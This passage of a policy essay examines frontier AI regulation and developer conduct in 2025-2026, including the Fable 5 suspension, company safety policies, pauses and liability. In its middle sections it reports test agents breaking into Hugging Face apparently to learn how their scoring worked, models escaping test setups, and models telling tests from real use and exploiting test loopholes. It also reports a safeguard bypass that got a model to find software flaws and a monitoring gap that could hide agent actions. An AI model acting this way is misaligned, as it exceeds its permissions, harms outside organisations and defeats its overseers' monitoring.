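Companies that train general-purpose models got no such relief and have had duties under the act since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, six days after the omnibus took effect, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, order a company to withdraw a model and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

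A company that uses AI to choose employees has more time to put precautions in place, while a frontier developer faces a regulator with real powers for the first time. How strictly the Commission will use them is still unclear.

### New state laws for frontier developers

Some American states have tightened their rules for frontier developers. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. New York's frontier safety law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed one too.

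California's law relies on disclosure and does not require developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's yearly revenue. A fine that size is unlikely by itself to deter a developer who expects to gain much more by being first. The plans that companies must publish may matter more, because customers, journalists and courts can compare them with what the companies do.

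### From pre-release clearance to voluntary access

In spring 2026 the Trump administration considered much stricter federal control. Anthropic, a frontier developer, had shown in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, an ability that would also be useful to hackers. By early May officials were discussing an order that would require companies to get government clearance before releasing certain models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

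Trump postponed signing an AI executive order in late May because he was concerned that it would get in the way of America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the text Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the postponed draft. One important change was to cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, which adds that some in the industry had wanted 14.

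Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered". Developers of covered models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance.

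### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power to restrict two Anthropic models that were already in use. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. The department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone.

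The US government issued a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 because Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same, and all eight that it tested reproduced the demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

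The US Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reason was three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on how to release current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

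The suspension also led Anthropic to train a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless requests more often. It is hard to judge whether the filter was worth 18 days without the model, because most of the public evidence about the danger comes from Anthropic.

The legal basis for controlling Fable 5 was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries but applied it to foreign nationals in general. It also treated access to a model as an export, although users receive only the model's answers, not the model itself. The administration had given up one possible legal basis when it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created an export category for model weights.

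### A licence in all but name

On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a wide launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no developer can treat a government request as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

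Two cases in one month show that officials can delay a model's release even where no statute requires a licence. In this respect, American control over frontier models became stricter than it had been under Biden, whose order only required companies to report. The two cases do not prove, however, that every future model will need approval.

Secrecy could make this control less useful for safety. In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework but decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The threat of suspension encourages care only if care makes suspension less likely. Suppose a suspension costs a developer $500 million. If officials suspend 10 percent of carefully tested models and 12 percent of carelessly tested ones, careful testing saves the developer an expected $10 million.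 If clear criteria changed those rates to 2 and 20 percent, careful testing would save an expected $90 million.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so a check before release would matter more for it than for a model like Fable 5, which its developer can switch off.

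### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord on AI safety. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company promised four layers of control:

- Technical controls to stop models from hacking or giving dangerous help with weapons.
- An internal team to check those controls.
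- An outside auditor.
- An independent committee of the board to make sure that managers fix what the auditors find.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. It resembles the pledges that Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, notes that it goes further because the companies agreed to let outside experts work inside them and raise the alarm. He also contrasts AI with aviation, where Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft as ready to fly. However, the Federal Aviation Administration delegated some of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees.

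At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each company will choose its own auditor, which is the accord's weak point. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the factories missed most of the violations. The accord would be more credible if someone else assigned the auditors and repeated some of their tests.

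Companies' voluntary promises could still have legal consequences. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it could face a claim that it misled its customers. The law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

### A patchwork of laws and the race with China

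Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies cannot easily follow fifty different ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA president Matt Schruers said that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He added that such conflicts cost small businesses the most.

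CCIA estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Butler (2025), who leads EPIC, replies in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. This is compatible with the argument against a patchwork of state laws, since a strict national rule would end the confusion as well as a weak one would.

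The case for weaker rules depends more on the concern that, if safety duties slow American companies down, China may get the most powerful systems first and use them against the United States. The administration has not always put this concern first. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced AI chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

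Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that giving up safety rules to win the AI race would leave every country less safe. He says the policy assumes that a lead will last, that safety rules slow innovation substantially, and that the faster country ends up more secure. He disputes the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. If a lead disappears within months, the danger a country accepted to gain it will outlast the advantage.

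Abiri responds to the third assumption by arguing that the dangers cross borders. A model that helps a small group build a biological weapon threatens people everywhere, no matter which country the model came from. Each government that loosens its rules to get ahead also gives its rivals a reason to loosen theirs, leaving all of them exposed to one another's mistakes.

This reply is the strongest part of his case, and it is consistent with the three-firm race described earlier, in which national rules made disaster much less likely even though they didn't apply to a foreign firm.

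Abiri's other two replies are less certain. A gap in test scores may not measure military or economic advantage, and even a short lead could be decisive if AI greatly speeds up its own development. Rapid copying also weakens the protection one country's rules can give, because people can misuse a foreign model instead. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

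### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft bill that would combine national AI safety rules with limits on state regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and undergo an independent audit every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, it would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

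Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into several bills and introduced the main safety provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Those developers would have to publish their plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. States could not add new duties for developers in those areas. According to Trahan's office, the bill would make the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois federal (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

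Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. In an outline of 19 November, she proposed that federal law override only weaker state laws. The bill would then set a minimum standard that states could exceed, instead of replacing state rules with federal ones, and would do little for companies that want one set of rules nationwide. Politico reports that she also wants audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

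When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a national AI law will need some Republican support even if Trump does not oppose it. It will need much more if he does, because overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

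## How AI companies have behaved as controls changed

Few binding safety rules are in force, so a frontier developer's own promises are its main restraint. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such measures are voluntary. A company can rewrite its own plan far more quickly than a government can repeal a rule, so changes to these plans are an early sign of how competition affects safety.

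### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

In April 2025 the company added a clause about competitors, which it describes in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises to do four things first:

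- Confirm that the risks have really changed.
- Announce the adjustment publicly.
- Check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- Keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of a model's ability to spread disinformation. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigns.

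Several companies could each meet the third condition and still add a meaningful amount of risk together. Suppose one developer's reckless release raises the yearly chance of a severe attack by 4 percentage points, and each similar release by another company adds 1 point. Three such companies could each decide that 1 point is not a meaningful increase, but together they would add 3 points. The promise to announce any change is more useful, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps it.

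Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its new policy dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The racing models partly support this, since a single careful firm reduced risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would, though that may still be worthwhile if the common rule's effect is large.

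The new policy relies more on public goals with target dates. One goal was for Anthropic to find weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside experts it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself. A goal like this can produce useful safety work, but it does not oblige the company to hold back a model if the work fails.

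Both changes fit the theory that firms loosen precautions when they doubt rivals will keep theirs. The evidence is unusually direct because each company cited its competitors' behaviour as a reason.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI said it had changed its approach to testing because models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it had built automated tests that could keep up, and that its experts still carried out longer studies.

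The number of days a company spends on testing doesn't show whether the company has become less careful. Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse. After airline deregulation, jet engines went longer between workshop visits without failing more often. But AI models have become harder to test. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A quick automated test may miss a model that behaves differently once customers are using it.

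### Models that reached outside systems

Since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that, during testing, their models did things the developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some models reached the internet and broke into websites, though without significant consequences so far, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d’IA*.

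The best-known case involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human help. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during incorrectly set up tests dating back to April.

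OpenAI tightened its controls after the July attack, but in September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These incidents are external harm, because the organisations affected had not agreed to take part in the tests. Whether the risk was excessive depends on what preventing them would have required. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power it needs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI also monitors its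 employees' use of any model that can operate tools.

If OpenAI could take these precautions in the autumn, it could probably have taken many of them in the spring. This suggests that it had taken too few precautions by its own later standards. Uber likewise found a way to run its software together with Volvo's emergency braking only after its car had killed someone. But OpenAI may have underestimated what its agents could do rather than knowingly put other companies' security at risk, since wrong settings in a test look more like carelessness than a calculated risk.

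### The pauses of 2026

The same companies also held back work that would have helped them compete:

| Start (2026) | Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Hacking tests by outside evaluators and some riskier kinds of training | The training, for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and tool use for its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
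| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI still described it as held back on 18 November |
| November | Anthropic | Early training of its next model, and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for the training |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. The company also applied its stricter rules to an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that GPT-6 Astra needed stronger safeguards and was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, a label that a company that cared only about speed would have had reason to avoid.

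Most of these pauses followed incidents and were short. OpenAI restarted training 11 days after the September incident. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the November delay as a precaution rather than a response to an incident. According to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), the company is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier. It will decide in January whether to extend the delay. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

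Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, agreed that the pace should slow and promised that his company would match Anthropic's commitment.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes companies copying each other's responsible practices as a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. If he is right, competition for staff can raise safety standards even while competition for customers lowers them. But he acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

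In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic encourages rivals to race on both speed and safety, and that the gain in safety doesn't justify the added speed if Anthropic's own safety standard is too low. He also disputes how much Anthropic has sacrificed. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases it may have had no choice.

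It is unclear how much Anthropic sacrificed with its latest pause. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Yet Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. At a company value of about $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of about $90 billion. Investors who thought a six-week delay would make Anthropic lose the AI race should have sold. However, the announcement followed a weekend of unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had made a major technical advance, so the rise does not prove that investors reward caution.

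Anthropic's first steps are also less cautious than its plans. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. This fits the racing models, in which firms may welcome a common rule but still race without one.

### How much Anthropic has to lose

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, which required it to publish its finances and list the risks to its business. These disclosures let readers check whether the conditions for careful or reckless behaviour hold at one large developer.

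Unlike the owners of a thrift with no equity left, Anthropic's owners have a lot to lose. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Its stock market value was $2 trillion on 19 November and has since fallen to about $1.3 trillion, which still depends mostly on future profits. The theory of franchise value predicts that owners with this much at stake will be careful. If a release adds 1 percentage point to the chance of an accident that destroys the company, the owners' expected loss rises by about $13 billion.

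But Anthropic can also lose those profits by being slow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports the company's warning that delaying a release for more tests could hurt its competitive position. Suppose a delay would let rivals take 2 percent of its value, or $26 billion. The owners gain from waiting only if it reduces the chance of losing the company by at least 2 percentage points. A higher franchise value makes both caution and speed more valuable, so we can't tell from it alone which the company will choose. The prudent bank in the earlier model faced no such conflict, because it could be patient without losing its licence.

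Anthropic's contracts could make the pressure worse. It has agreed to pay SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $5.6 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that many of Anthropic's costs are fixed, while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models.

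For now the company can easily afford a delay. If its growth slowed sharply, the company would have large bills and a strong reason to release its next product quickly. Even a careful developer might then gamble as the Texas thrifts did after the property crash.

Anthropic's legal structure offers some protection against shareholders who want speed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company that must balance its owners' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and a public purpose. A trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. This protection depends on the judgement of the people who hold the votes. At Boeing, the main danger was managers who misjudged a risk that was terrible for shareholders too. Anthropic's structure is also new, and nobody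 knows how it would work if the company were short of money.

### Whether accidents cost developers revenue

Unlike the owner of an idle reactor, an AI developer that stops training can keep selling its existing models, so an accident during testing delays its work but does not immediately reduce its income.

The developers do not seem to have lost many customers over the incidents of 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reached its $2 trillion valuation less than four months after disclosing its own breaches. Both companies paid for more monitoring and accepted delays, but mostly by choice. Losing many customers would have given them a stronger commercial reason to prevent the next incident.

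Paying customers hurt by a fault, however, can switch to another supplier. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists loss of customers and revenue among the possible results of harmful behaviour by its models.

Most of the racing models assume that a disaster at one developer would harm all developers. Anthropic similarly warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

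### Who would pay for a disaster

In the United States, people harmed by an AI system mostly rely on state laws about negligence and defective products. They usually have to show that the developer was careless or the product defective, and that this caused the harm. That could be hard to prove if a criminal misused the model or if only the developer knows how it works. A new European directive makes producers liable for harm caused by defective software, such as injury and damage to private property, without proof of carelessness. It applies only to products sold from 9 December 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

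Insurance is unlikely to fill the gap. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, has offered them wording that excludes generative AI claims from ordinary business cover. Anthropic told investors that it might not find insurance for some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic incident.

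If insurers will not cover the largest AI risks, developers, unlike the Texas oil drillers, cannot earn lower premiums by reducing those risks. The AI industry also has no equivalent of the fund that American reactor owners must pay into after a nuclear accident.

Anthropic's wealth would cover a large accident but not the worst ones. Its $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments could pay for $100 billion in damage. American transport officials value a prevented death at more than $10 million, so an accident that killed a million people would be a loss of more than $10 trillion. The owners could lose at most the $1.3 trillion their shares are worth, or about 13 percent of the loss. Victims would get far less, because the shares would be worth little after such a disaster and the company's cash would cover only about 1 percent of the loss.

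Limited liability therefore matters even for a company this rich. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly because securities law requires companies to disclose what could hurt their investors, and harm to other people counts only if it would also cost the company money.

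Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts judged AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing AI risks, but users and the general public most exposed to them. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard.

The experts also estimated a 16.6 percent chance that, without further precautions, competition among developers or governments would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming practical precautions, they put five risks above 10 percent, and competition was not among them. This suggests that they thought the danger from competition was easier to reduce than some others. These estimates are opinions rather than measured frequencies, and the experts gave them in late 2025, before any of the incidents described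 above.

### Who can look inside the companies

American officials have no general right to inspect AI developers, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. Most of what the public knows about the incidents comes from the companies or from reviewers they invited.

In a pilot review, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified this by late October.

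A bank supervisor in the same position could return to check and order further changes, whereas METR and Redwood can only ask to return and request changes. They are more independent than Boeing's certification staff, but their access still depends on the company they are reviewing. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators inside the company. A law guaranteeing evaluators' access would make it harder for either company to end the arrangement after an embarrassing report.

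A group of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Since the summer, OpenAI has also required "safety cases", in which staff must argue from evidence that a model is safe enough. This could catch honest mistakes, but it is less likely to stop executives who are determined to release a model, because they make the final decision, although a board committee can oversee it.

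Even good inspectors would have trouble judging how well all this works. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes the world's methods for managing AI risk as immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and large gaps in the evidence. AI developers have no agreed measure comparable to the airlines' count of accidents per million flights.

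### Why this is not evidence that deregulation caused the conduct

Companies loosened some promises after President Trump took office, but the government had not required those promises. The reporting order he repealed in January 2025 did not require OpenAI to keep its safeguards regardless of what its rivals did, nor did it require Anthropic to pause, so both companies could have made the same changes if the order had stayed in force.

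Revenue and model capabilities grew while controls were changing. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, which raised the reward for speed regardless of the rules. Models also became more able to break out of badly built test environments, so incidents would probably have become more common in 2026 even if developers had been as careful as before. Companies also searched their records more thoroughly after July, which would raise the number of known incidents even if the true number had stayed the same.

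The pauses are just as hard to explain. Developers may have feared another accident, or they may have wanted to avoid stricter laws. In June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and by September federal officials were investigating several AI companies. Anthropic was also about to sell shares. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that companies would hold back without the threat of government action.

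Researchers can't separate these causes with a natural experiment, as they could when the Little Rock office lost its supervisors. A frontier developer usually trains one model and sells it in many states and countries, so a strict rule in California or Brussels can change how the company builds the model for everyone and leave no unaffected group for comparison.

Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Better evidence may come slowly because only a handful of companies train frontier models. California's strictest duties apply only above a revenue threshold, so researchers could in principle compare companies slightly above and below it. The study of nineteenth-century banks compared towns in this way, but it had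 many towns to work with.
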